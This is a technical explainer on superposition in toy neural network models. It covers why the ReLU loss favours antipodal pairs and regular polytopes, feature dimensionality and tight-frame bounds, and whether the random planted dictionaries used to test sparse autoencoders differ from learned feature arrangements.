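# Learned polytope arrangements and random feature directions in toy models of superposition

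## The toy model, feature directions and dictionary tests

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French or an image containing a curve. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, took up the idea because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to observe superposition directly. These networks often arranged the stored features as regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

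Researchers have no list of a large network's features, so they estimate them with dictionary learning, a family of methods that break each pattern of activity into a few recurring parts. They test these methods on synthetic data built from parts they chose themselves. These parts are usually random directions, which do not form the regular arrangements, such as pentagons, that toy models can learn.

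### Features, directions and overlap

A layer with m neurons turns each input into a list of m numbers, the activation vector. The toy models and the dictionary methods both assume that each feature has its own fixed direction in m-dimensional space, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's value. If only features 1 and 2 are present, with values x_1 and x_2, the vector is x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2, where W_i is the direction of feature i. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has rigorously proved it, list counterexamples, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

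At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so when the number of features n exceeds m, some pairs of feature directions cannot be perpendicular. The overlap of two feature directions is their dot product, W_i · W_j. For directions of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The overcompleteness, n/m, is the number of features per dimension.

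Measuring feature 1 by projecting the activation vector onto W_1 also picks up a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with W_1. This error is called interference. It stays tolerable as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts overlapping directions as superposition only if a single decoder can recover every stored feature to within a stated tolerance.

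Researchers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and dictionary elements among them. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. None of these definitions gives a researcher the list of features in a particular language model. Its developers chose the architecture, data and loss but not the internal directions, and training leaves no record of what each direction represents. Researchers can't determine the features from the activation vectors either, because different sets of directions can add up to the same vectors. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) name this missing ground truth as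 a key difficulty in improving dictionary methods.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues got round the difficulty by making the features themselves. In their toy model a feature is simply one coordinate of the input vector x, which has n coordinates. They think of x as the activity of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature, and they ask whether a narrower layer can hold the same information. The model compresses x to m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

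h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its i-th column, W_i, is the direction of feature i. The vector h is the hidden layer. The second step uses the transpose W^T, which swaps the rows and columns of W, so the readout of feature i is the projection of h onto W_i, the same direction that wrote the feature into h, plus an adjustable bias b_i. Elhage and colleagues used the same matrix in both steps to make clear which direction belongs to which feature.

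The ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Superposition in the toy model depends on it. Without the ReLU, the model does best by giving each of the m most important features its own dimension and dropping the rest, much as principal component analysis would. When interference pushes a readout below zero, the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct value for an absent feature. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive errors too, but it also slightly shrinks the readouts of features that are present.

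Each input value x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The activation probability is p = 1 − S, so with 20 features and S = 0.95, an average of one feature is active per input. In the basic experiments, all features share the same S and are active independently of one another. Values are never negative, which leaves the direction opposite each feature's own free for another feature to use. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary and say that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

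Training adjusts W and b to lower a weighted squared error, summed over inputs and features:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature of importance 1 adds twice as much to the loss as the same error on a feature of importance 0.5. The loss contains no term for angles or shapes, so any geometry in W comes from the reconstruction task and the course of training.

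### Why a table of overlaps describes the geometry

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b). The directions therefore affect the output only through the n × n matrix W^T W. Its entry in row i and column j is the overlap W_i · W_j, so the diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions.

Rotating all the feature directions together does not change this table. If R is a rotation of the hidden space, W becomes RW and the table becomes W^T R^T R W, which equals W^T W because R^T R is the identity. The output and the loss are also unchanged, so two training runs can end with quite different numbers in W and still contain the same pentagon. Conversely, two sets of directions with the same table differ at most by a rotation or a reflection. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot W^T W for most purposes, and comparing a learned set of directions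 with a random one only requires comparing their tables.

Rotating feature directions changes which features each neuron responds to. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with a different neuron's axis, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the other. A neuron with mixed responses is therefore weak evidence of superposition, and one has to check whether the feature directions overlap.

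### Sparse autoencoders and planted dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates each activation vector h as a sparse, non-negative combination of learned directions. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Uh + a), which is usually much longer than h and consists mostly of zeros. Its decoder uses the entries of z to weight the columns of D, giving the reconstruction Dz + c. Each column of D, together with the entry of z that multiplies it, is an atom, and the atoms form the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts U, a, D and c to lower the squared error of the reconstruction while keeping z sparse, either through a penalty on the sum of its entries or by keeping only the k largest. In a sense the SAE runs the toy model backwards, mapping the m-dimensional h to a sparse vector of feature activations. But it receives only h, not x or W, and a good reconstruction of h does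 not guarantee that the atoms match the directions that produced it.

Testing whether an SAE's atoms match the true features requires data with a known answer, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that only synthetic models provide it. The experimenter first fixes n directions of length 1, called the planted dictionary, to serve as the true features. They then generate activation vectors by switching on a few features at a time and adding up their directions. Finally, they train an SAE on those vectors alone and compare its atoms with the planted directions.

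The AI safety company Conjecture ran an early test of this kind in 2022, described in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Its planted dictionary had twice as many directions as dimensions, sampled uniformly from a sphere. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set up a harder version of the test, drawing 3,200 directions uniformly from the sphere in 100 dimensions. In the simpler of their two settings, every feature had an activation probability of 0.00625, so an average of 20 were active per input. They trained SAEs with 3,200 atoms and scored each planted direction by its cosine with the nearest atom, with 0.8 as the threshold for a match. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), other tests often use the absolute value of the cosine. Under that rule, an atom that points in exactly the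 opposite direction also counts as a match.

### Learned or random: does it change the verdict?

Such a test generates its activation vectors with h = Wx, the toy model's first equation, and can use the same sparse inputs. The difference is where W comes from. The toy model learns its directions because they lower a loss, whereas the experimenter usually draws the planted dictionary at random. As an exception, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a test that takes its directions from an SAE already trained on a language model. The question is whether an SAE could find random directions but miss learned ones, or the reverse.

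Five directions in a plane show how much a learned arrangement can differ from a random one. With five equally important features, two hidden dimensions and an activation probability of 0.05, Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon. A random draw might instead put the five directions at 12, 37, 131, 204 and 240 degrees. We take every direction in both sets to have length 1. Each set has ten pairs of directions.

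| | Regular pentagon | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Positive overlaps | 0.31 (five pairs) | 0.91, 0.81, 0.29 |
| Negative overlaps | −0.81 (five pairs) | −0.07, −0.33, −0.48, −0.67, −0.92, −0.97, −0.98 |
| Sum of squared overlaps, counting each pair twice | 7.5 | 10.2 |

Shi and colleagues use a general bound to show that the pentagon's sum of 7.5 is the lowest possible for five directions of length 1 in a plane. The average for random draws is 10, so the random draw in the table has a typical sum.

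When one feature in the pentagon is switched on with value 1, the toy model's rule gives readouts of −0.81 for two of the other features and 0.31 for the remaining two. The ReLU turns the negative readouts into zero, and a bias of −0.31 brings the positive ones to zero as well. The bias also cuts the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69, but the trained model compensates by lengthening its feature directions. In the random draw, switching on the feature at 12 degrees produces a reading of 0.91 for the feature at 37 degrees. A bias large enough to remove that error would also remove nearly all of the true signal.

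An SAE fits its own encoder and need not use this readout, but close directions also distort the scoring. A single atom halfway between the directions at 12 and 37 degrees has a cosine of 0.98 with both. Matching each direction only to its nearest atom would therefore count two directions as learned when the SAE had learned one blurred version of them. The pentagon can also be miscounted, because under the unsigned cosine an atom exactly on one of its directions scores 0.81 against two of the others, just above a threshold of 0.8.

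Random directions tend to overlap more in a plane than in a space with many dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.1 in size, and a near-coincidence like the one at 12 and 37 degrees practically never happens. Overlaps in the learned shapes do not shrink in the same way, because an opposite pair has an overlap of −1 in any number of dimensions. So in a large space, the random dictionary has many small overlaps, while a dictionary of opposite pairs has one overlap of −1 per pair and is otherwise perpendicular. It is hard to predict which is worse for an SAE. When 20 features are active together, many small overlaps add up to background noise. Two features in opposite directions do not affect each other's readings unless both are active, in which case they partly or wholly cancel.

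The answer affects how far one can trust a bad result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who plant random directions and then nudge them slightly apart, regard their benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails even when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. That inference holds only if the planted directions are no harder to recover than the real ones, which nobody can check by inspection. Planting pentagons would not necessarily make a test more realistic, since Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that their shapes were at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

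## Why the loss favours opposite and evenly spread directions

The toy model's loss measures only reconstruction error, so any preference for particular angles must come from that error. For very sparse features, the expected loss reduces to a fairly short formula in the overlaps between feature directions, and most of the shapes follow from it.

### Splitting the loss by the number of active features

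Elhage and colleagues group the expected loss by how many features are active on an input:

L = S^n L_0 + (1 − S) S^(n−1) L_1 + (1 − S)² S^(n−2) L_2 + …

Here L_k is the sum of the average errors for every choice of k active features, and the factor in front of it is the probability of each such choice. In the pentagon experiment, with five features and p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and just over 2% have two or more.

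On an empty input the hidden vector is zero and the readout of feature i is ReLU(b_i), so L_0 = Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)². This term penalises positive biases and does not depend on the directions at all. The directions first matter in L_1. If only feature i is active, with value x, then h = xW_i, and every feature j gets the readout ReLU(W_j·W_i x + b_j). Hence

L_1 = Σ_i E[ I_i (x − ReLU(|W_i|² x + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i x + b_j)² ]

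where E is the average over the active feature's value. The first part is the error on the active feature. The second is the interference it causes in features that should read zero.

L_1 dominates the terms with more active features only when np is small, which is a stronger condition than small p. With 400 features and p = 0.05, an average of 20 are active, and inputs with exactly one active feature almost never occur. The one-active analysis can still apply if the directions fall into orthogonal blocks, which are groups lying in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Features in different blocks have zero overlap, so the loss splits into a separate sum for each block, and only the number of active features within a block matters. In a block of two features with p = 0.05, exactly one is active on 9.5% of inputs and both are active on 0.25%. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about features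 that interfere with only a few others. The one-active term therefore remains a good guide once blocks exist, but this does not prove that training has to form them.

### Negative overlap is free

Suppose that all stored features have length 1 and all biases are zero. The active feature then reads correctly, and L_1 contains only interference and the cost of dropped features. The ReLU removes the interference from negative overlaps, while an overlap of +0.8 leaves an error of 0.8x. With equal importances of 1, this gives

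L_1 / E[x²] = (number of dropped features) + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i·W_j)²

The sum counts each pair twice because either feature can disturb the other. E[x²] is the average squared value of an active feature, which is 1/3 for values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. It is also the loss from dropping one feature and reading it as zero, so it is a convenient unit.

A negative bias also reduces the error from positive overlap. With an overlap of c and a bias of −β, where β is at most c, the unwanted readout stays at zero until x exceeds β/c. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) derives a closed formula showing that, for uniform values, the average squared error of this readout falls from c²/3 to (c − β)³/(3c). A bias that cancels half the overlap therefore removes seven eighths of the interference error.

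The same bias also adds error to its own feature's output when that feature is active. For a feature direction of length 1, this error is β² − (2/3)β³. When β is small, the bias reduces interference error in proportion to β but adds error only in proportion to β², so a slightly negative bias lowers the loss whenever a feature has any positive overlap. If there is no positive overlap, a negative bias has no benefit.

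### Why a linear model never gains

Without the ReLU, an overlap of −0.8 produces a reading of −0.8x for an absent feature, which adds as much to the loss as a reading of +0.8x. So only the size of an overlap matters, and superposition can't reduce the loss below what the model achieves by dropping features.

When n independent features have equal importance and variance σ², the best bias absorbs their means, and the remaining expected loss is σ² times the sum of squared differences between the entries of W^T W and those of the identity matrix. W^T W has rank at most m, and Shi and colleagues note that a matrix of rank m must differ from the n × n identity by at least n − m on this measure. A model that stores m features along perpendicular directions and drops the other n − m reaches this minimum, so no other arrangement has a lower loss.

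The minimum loss for five features in a plane is 3σ² under the linear readout. A pentagon of unit-length directions has a loss of 7.5σ². Shrinking the directions to a squared length of 0.4 lowers the loss to 3σ², the same as dropping three features. Sparsity does not break this tie, because p affects both losses only through their shared factor σ².

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that shows the benefit of the ReLU has two features and a single hidden dimension. Shi and colleagues analyse this case for on/off features, which equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

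The model can give feature 1 the whole dimension and always output zero for feature 2. This gives a squared error of 1 whenever feature 2 is active, so the expected loss is p. Alternatively, it can store the features as an antipodal pair, with W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1. The hidden value is then x_1 − x_2, and the readouts are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). These are correct unless both features are active, in which case the features cancel and both readouts are zero. That happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the expected loss is 2p².

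The pair has the lower loss when 2p² < p, which means p < 1/2. At p = 0.05 its loss is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for the alternative. A linear readout of the same hidden value explains only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are.

Shi and colleagues point out that the model can do better than reading the dropped feature as zero. Predicting its mean, p, lowers the loss from p to p(1 − p), and the plain pair has a lower loss than this only below p = 1/3. But adding a small positive bias to the pair, and shortening its directions slightly to compensate, gives a compromise between the correct outputs for "both absent" and "both present" and lowers the pair's loss to 2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). This is less than p(1 − p) for every p below 1/2, the original threshold.

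The threshold depends on features being either on or off. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, two simultaneously active features usually cancel only in part. With zero biases, the expected loss is p²/3 for the opposite pair and p/3 for dropping a feature, so the pair has the lower loss at any p below 1.

### Charges on a sphere

With more dimensions, feature directions can be separated by a range of angles. Elhage and colleagues compare choosing these angles to the Thomson problem, which is to place equal charges on a sphere so that their electrostatic energy is as low as possible. The comparison holds when importances are equal, biases are zero, and a fixed number of features have length 1 while the rest have length 0. Because the number of dropped features is then constant, only the interference sum remains to be minimised. Each stored feature is a point on the unit sphere in m dimensions,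 and the points repel one another.

In the toy model, the repulsion energy of two directions is the squared cosine of the angle between them up to 90 degrees and exactly zero beyond that. The energy of two electric charges, by contrast, grows without limit as they approach and never quite reaches zero as they separate. Two features in the toy model can share one direction with a finite loss, but at length 1 sharing adds 2 units of loss, while dropping one of the features adds only 1.

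Since the repulsion stops at 90 degrees, the toy model often has ties where a stricter problem has a single answer. One such problem is to place points on a sphere so as to maximise the smallest distance between any two. *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (2017) explains that in three dimensions the answers for two, three and four points are an opposite pair, an equally spaced triangle on a great circle and a tetrahedron. In the toy model, however, three perpendicular directions tie with the triangle in L_1 because both have zero interference, and the perpendicular directions do better once several features are active together. The Thomson analogy is therefore more useful for suggesting candidate shapes than for choosing between them.

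### How many directions can avoid positive overlap

An arrangement with zero biases has no one-active loss if every feature has length 1 and no pair has a positive overlap. At most 2m features can meet this condition in m dimensions, because that is the maximum number of non-zero vectors whose pairwise dot products are all zero or negative. Fuglede (2014) gives a full proof in *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix*, and the core of the proof is a short induction.

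On a line, at most one such vector can point each way, so the limit is 2. In m dimensions, pick one vector of the set and call it v, scaled to length 1. At most one other vector can point exactly opposite to v, because two that did would have a positive dot product with each other. Set v and its opposite, if there is one, aside. Now replace each remaining vector u by its projection onto the space perpendicular to v, which is u' = u − (u·v)v. For two of these projections,

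u'·w' = u·w − (u·v)(w·v)

The first term on the right is zero or negative. The product (u·v)(w·v) is zero or positive because both factors are zero or negative, so subtracting it leaves the right side zero or negative. No remaining vector is parallel to v, so none of the projections is zero. The projections therefore form a set of the same kind in m − 1 dimensions, which by induction has at most 2(m − 1) members. Adding back the two vectors set aside gives at most 2m.

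A set can reach 2m vectors only if every vector has its opposite in the set. Any other vector must have a non-positive dot product with both members of an opposite pair, which is possible only if it is perpendicular to them. So a set of size 2m must consist of m mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors.

The same shape solves the packing problem. Kuperberg, in *An extremum property characterizing the n-dimensional regular cross-polytope*, credits Rankin with the result that 2m points on a sphere form m perpendicular opposite pairs when the smallest distance between them is as large as possible. Kuperberg's work also implies that the largest possible minimum angle is 90 degrees for every number of points from m + 2 to 2m. With 2m + 1 points, some pair must be less than 90 degrees apart.

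Smaller sets have only slightly more freedom. Fuglede proves that any set without positive dot products splits in exactly one way into mutually perpendicular groups that cannot split further. He also proves that a group spanning r dimensions has either r or r + 1 members. A group of r + 1 forms a simplex, which is an antipodal pair for r = 1, a triangle for r = 2 and a tetrahedron for r = 3. These are the shapes that incur no loss when one feature is active.

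It also follows that n features can all avoid positive overlap in m dimensions only if they form at least n − m mutually perpendicular groups. In three dimensions, four features can form a tetrahedron. Five need at least two groups, and can form a triangle and an antipodal pair, or two antipodal pairs and a single direction. Six need three antipodal pairs. As the number of features in the same space increases, the arrangements without positive overlap split into smaller groups.

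Nothing so far requires the simplexes to be regular. Montana State University's *Vectors with Mutually Obtuse Angles*, a teaching note, gives the example (0, 0, 1), (0, 2, −1), (3, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1). All six dot products are −1, but the vectors have different lengths, and after scaling to length 1 they form an irregular tetrahedron. This tetrahedron has the same L_1 as a regular one. Their losses can differ only in the terms with several active features, where a negative overlap lowers the model's output for a feature that is present.

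Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect a regular simplex when all features are alike. A model that stores m + 1 features in m dimensions has to lose one direction of the input space. If the features are sparse and equally important, losing the direction (1, 1, …, 1), in which all features rise together, does the least harm. Projecting the input axes onto the space perpendicular to that direction produces a regular simplex.

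### Five and six features in a plane

A plane can hold four features without positive overlap if they form two perpendicular antipodal pairs. With a fifth, the model must either drop one or represent some features with positive overlap.

With unit-length directions and zero biases, two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped give a loss of exactly 1, in units of E[x²]. In the pentagon, only the five positive overlaps of 0.309 contribute to the loss. Each overlap's square, 0.0955, is counted twice, so the pentagon's loss is 0.955, which is less than 5% lower.

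With six features, neighbours in a regular hexagon are 60 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.5, so the twelve terms of 0.25 add up to a loss of 3. The loss is only 1.955 for a pentagon with the sixth feature dropped, and 2 for two antipodal pairs with two features dropped, so by these figures a hexagon should never appear.

Bias and length change this. Chen and colleagues studied the toy model on data where each input has exactly one active feature, which isolates the one-active term. They proved that the regular polygons with five to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero, and calculated the length and bias for each. The last column below gives their losses converted to the same units.

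| Features | Arrangement | Unit length, zero bias | Adjusted length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two antipodal pairs, one dropped | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Pentagon | 0.955 | 0.24 |
| 6 | Two antipodal pairs, two dropped | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Pentagon, one dropped | 1.955 | 1.24 |
| 6 | Hexagon | 3 | 0.87 |

Adjusting the lengths and biases doesn't help the antipodal pairs, which have no positive overlap to suppress and so stay at length 1 and bias 0. The pentagon's directions lengthen to 1.17 and its biases fall to −0.28, which cuts its loss to a quarter. Most of the pentagon's advantage therefore comes from the bias. Interference accounts for only about 0.07 of the remaining 0.24, and the rest is error on the active feature. The model outputs zero for that feature when its value is below 0.21 and slightly overestimates it when its value is near 1.

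For six features, the order reverses and the hexagon beats the pentagon. The hexagon needs a length of 1.32 and a bias of −0.62, so the model outputs zero for any value below 0.35. It therefore represents the sixth feature at the expense of weak activations of all six. For seven features, the same formula gives 1.75 for a heptagon and 1.87 for a hexagon with one feature dropped, which is a much smaller margin.

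Chen and colleagues also found solutions in which a dropped feature has a small positive bias, so the model outputs a constant for it, which reduces the loss. With five features, this reduces the loss of the two antipodal pairs from 1 to 0.85. The reduction is that large only because their data contain no empty inputs. At p = 0.05, where most inputs in the five-feature experiment are empty, the best constant reduces the loss from a dropped feature by less than 4%.

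Training may not find the hexagon, even though its loss is lower. In training runs with six features, Chen and colleagues saw the arrangement change from two antipodal pairs to a pentagon, but never from a pentagon to a hexagon. In the blog post *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, Jain (2025) obtained both pentagons and hexagons, depending on the starting weights and the training algorithm. The post also outlines a calculation by Tom Henighan of Anthropic in which five is the best number of features to store in a plane. The calculation's simplifying assumptions evidently matter, since using the exact length and bias changes the result considerably.

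The distribution of feature values also matters. If an active feature always had the value 1, the model could achieve zero loss with any regular polygon in the one-active limit. For the hexagon, a squared length of 2 and a bias of −1 give the active feature a reading of 2 − 1 = 1 and each neighbour a reading of 1 − 1 = 0. The hexagon has a nonzero loss in the table because no single bias works for both weak and strong activations.

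### A different objective gives different blocks

All of this rests on a ReLU readout that has to rebuild each feature separately. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a model with a different task. Its input features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so they take both signs. The target is a single number, y = Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The model computes h = Wx, squares the m entries of h, and adds them up together with a bias. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

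(κ − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when values are mostly near zero and occasionally large. The first sum is the error in the weight given to each true term x_i². The second comes from products x_i x_j, which overlapping directions add to the output although the target contains none. Overlap enters only through its square, so in this model an antipodal pair is no better than two features on the same direction.

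Superposition can still reduce the loss, for a different reason. Take two features of importance 1 in one dimension. Dropping one gives a loss of κ − 1. If both share the dimension, the loss is lowest when each has squared length (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and it is then 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Sharing gives the lower loss exactly when κ is greater than 3. Scherlis and colleagues derive the same threshold for any number of features. At or below it, the m most important features each get their own dimension and the model ignores the rest. Above it, features of intermediate importance share dimensions.

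Sparsity raises the kurtosis, so the result partly agrees with the ReLU model. For a feature that is non-zero with probability p and then uniform over a range symmetric around zero, κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. But the threshold is on kurtosis, so the sparsity required depends on how the non-zero values are distributed. If they were always plus or minus one fixed size, κ would be 1/p, and sharing would help only when p is below 1/3.

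The two models differ more in the shapes they favour. For four features of length 1 in a plane, the squared overlaps sum to 4 whether the features form two perpendicular antipodal pairs or a fan at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The quadratic model therefore has the same loss for both. With zero biases, the ReLU model has a loss of 0 for the antipodal pairs and 3 for the fan, because three pairs of neighbouring directions in the fan have an overlap of 0.71.

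Scherlis and colleagues found that the shared features formed one large block in their model but tended to form many small ones in the ReLU model. They explain this through the lengths of the directions. In a small block, the features' shares of a dimension must add up to a whole number, which restricts how the model can divide its space, but each block can have its own scale. One large block allows any division of the space, but it ties the length of each direction to its feature's share. The quadratic loss favours exactly that relation, so this constraint does not increase the loss. They suggest, more tentatively, that the ReLU model does better with lengths that a single large block would not allow.

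## The polytopes that appear and the share of a dimension each feature gets

Elhage and colleagues found the ReLU model's small blocks in an experiment with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. They made the features independent, equally important and equally sparse, and trained the toy model at many levels of sparsity. As long as n is much larger than m, adding features changes almost nothing, and doubling m doubles the number of features the model stores.

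"Toy Models of Superposition" estimates the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all 400 feature directions. This total, written |W|_F², works as a count because a stored feature has a squared length near 1 and a dropped feature has one near 0. The ratio m/|W|_F² is then the number of dimensions per stored feature.

The ratio falls as the features become sparser, but it levels off at 1 and again at 1/2. On the second plateau, which covers a wide range of sparsity, the model stores about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs. Sixty is 2m, the largest number of features that can be stored without positive overlap between any two.

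The ratio can plateau at 1 without 30 features having a dimension each. When every feature is always active, nothing singles out the individual features, and the model can store 30 perpendicular mixtures of all 400. The squared lengths still add up to 30, but the average feature contributes only 0.075. The ratio also understates each feature's share in a pentagon, because the directions are longer than 1. At the length of 1.17 calculated earlier, the ratio is 0.29, although five features share two dimensions and should get 0.4 each.

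### A share for each feature

Elhage and colleagues therefore defined a separate number for each feature, its feature dimensionality:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The denominator projects every feature direction, including W_i, onto the line of feature i and adds up the squares. Multiplying top and bottom by |W_i|² gives an equivalent form:

D_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

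Scherlis and colleagues call the same quantity "capacity" and set it to 0 for a feature whose direction has length 0. The j = i term in the denominator equals the numerator, so D_i is at most 1. It reaches 1 only if W_i is perpendicular to every other feature direction. Lengthening all the directions by the same factor does not change D_i, which removes the problem with the pentagon.

Scherlis and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance, D_i is also the squared correlation between a feature's value and its readout before the bias and the ReLU. For an antipodal pair, D_i is 1/2, so a linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance.

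However, squaring the overlaps discards their signs, so two features stored on the same direction also get 1/2 each, even though the ReLU model can't recover them separately. D_i therefore measures how features share space, but its value alone does not show how accurately the model reconstructs them.

### The shapes and their fractions

When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature at every sparsity, many of the points fell on horizontal lines at a few simple fractions. Each line between 0 and 1 corresponds to a polytope, which is a polygon, a polyhedron or a similar shape in any number of dimensions, with one feature at each corner. The fractions follow from the overlaps. For directions of length 1:

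- In an antipodal pair, a feature has an overlap of 1 with itself and −1 with its partner, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In a triangle, it has an overlap of −1/2 with each of two others, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a tetrahedron, it has an overlap of −1/3 with each of three others, so D_i = 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4.
- In a pentagon, it has an overlap of 0.309 with two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two features, so D_i = 1/(1 + 0.191 + 1.309) = 2/5.

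The fifth shape, the square antiprism, has eight corners in three dimensions. It is a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees, so that each top corner lines up with the middle of a bottom edge and eight triangles join the two squares. Each feature's squared overlaps, including the one with itself, add up to 8/3, so D_i = 3/8. Moving the squares slightly closer together, until all the edges are equally long, lowers D_i only to 0.366.

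| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D_i | Features stored if it fills 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 40 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 45 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 75 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 80 |

Dropped features also form a line at 0. Elhage and colleagues believe that a line at 1 is missing only because aligning the model's dimensions with single features has no benefit when features are dense.

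In every row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove that this holds for any tight frame of unit-length directions, so different shapes can have the same fraction. They point out that an untwisted cube gives 3/8, as the antiprism does. But their losses differ. With zero biases and directions of length 1, the one-active loss is 2.67 for the cube and 2.08 for the antiprism, in the units used earlier. Three antipodal pairs with two features dropped would have a loss of 2, so the antiprism presumably needs a negative bias to do better.

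### Why the shares add up to at most m

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the D_i added up to the number of hidden dimensions when the features were, in some sense, efficiently packed. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the sum can never exceed this number. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Fred Zhang connected the sum to the leverage score, a standard quantity, which leads to a short proof of this bound.

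Take any direction x in the hidden space and consider the fraction

(W_i·x)² / Σ_j (W_j·x)²

Feature i contributes a fraction of the features' total squared projection onto a direction x. D_i is this fraction when x points along W_i, and feature i's leverage score is the largest value of the fraction over all x. So D_i is at most the leverage score.

We still have to show that the leverage scores add up to m, assuming that the feature directions span the hidden space. We can stretch the space linearly until the denominator equals 1 for every x of length 1. This leaves the leverage scores unchanged, because each x after stretching corresponds to some x before it. If V_i is the stretched version of W_i, the fraction is now (V_i·x)² for x of length 1. Its maximum is |V_i|², reached when x points along V_i. Along each of the m axes, the squared coordinates of all the V_i add up to 1, so the leverage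 scores |V_i|² add up to m.

The sum of the D_i reaches m only if each feature's own direction already gives the largest fraction. Ivanov and colleagues write this condition as F W_i = λW_i for some number λ, where F = WW^T is an m × m matrix and the denominator above is x^T F x. This means that F stretches W_i without turning it. Because F is symmetric, directions that it stretches by different factors are perpendicular. The features therefore fall into groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and F stretches everything within each subspace by the same factor. Each group is then a tight frame, in the general sense that its squared projections have the same total along every line in its subspace. Conversely, any set of tight frames in mutually perpendicular subspaces reaches the bound.

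In a unit-length tight frame of p features in d dimensions, the total squared length p is spread evenly over the d dimensions, so λ = p/d and D_i = d/p, as in the table. A tight frame does not need equal angles. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the name equiangular tight frame only for sets of unit vectors in which all overlaps have the same size. The antipodal pair, triangle and tetrahedron qualify, but the pentagon does not because its overlaps have two different sizes.

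Features in a tight frame can also differ in length, in which case D_i = |W_i|²/λ. For example, if two features point in opposite directions along one line and have squared lengths of 1 and 1/2, then λ is 1.5 and the features get 2/3 and 1/3 of the dimension. A feature with D_i = 2/3 is therefore not necessarily part of a triangle, although unequal lengths are less likely when the features are all alike.

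Two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane fall short of the bound. Each has D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so the total is 1.6 out of a possible 2. If the directions were perpendicular, each feature would have a full dimension.

Ivanov and colleagues checked how close trained models come to the bound. They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, varying m from 16 to 512 and S from 0 to 0.99. The sum of the D_i was close to m throughout, but fell slightly short at high sparsity. They then assumed exact equality and derived that all features lie in tight frames.

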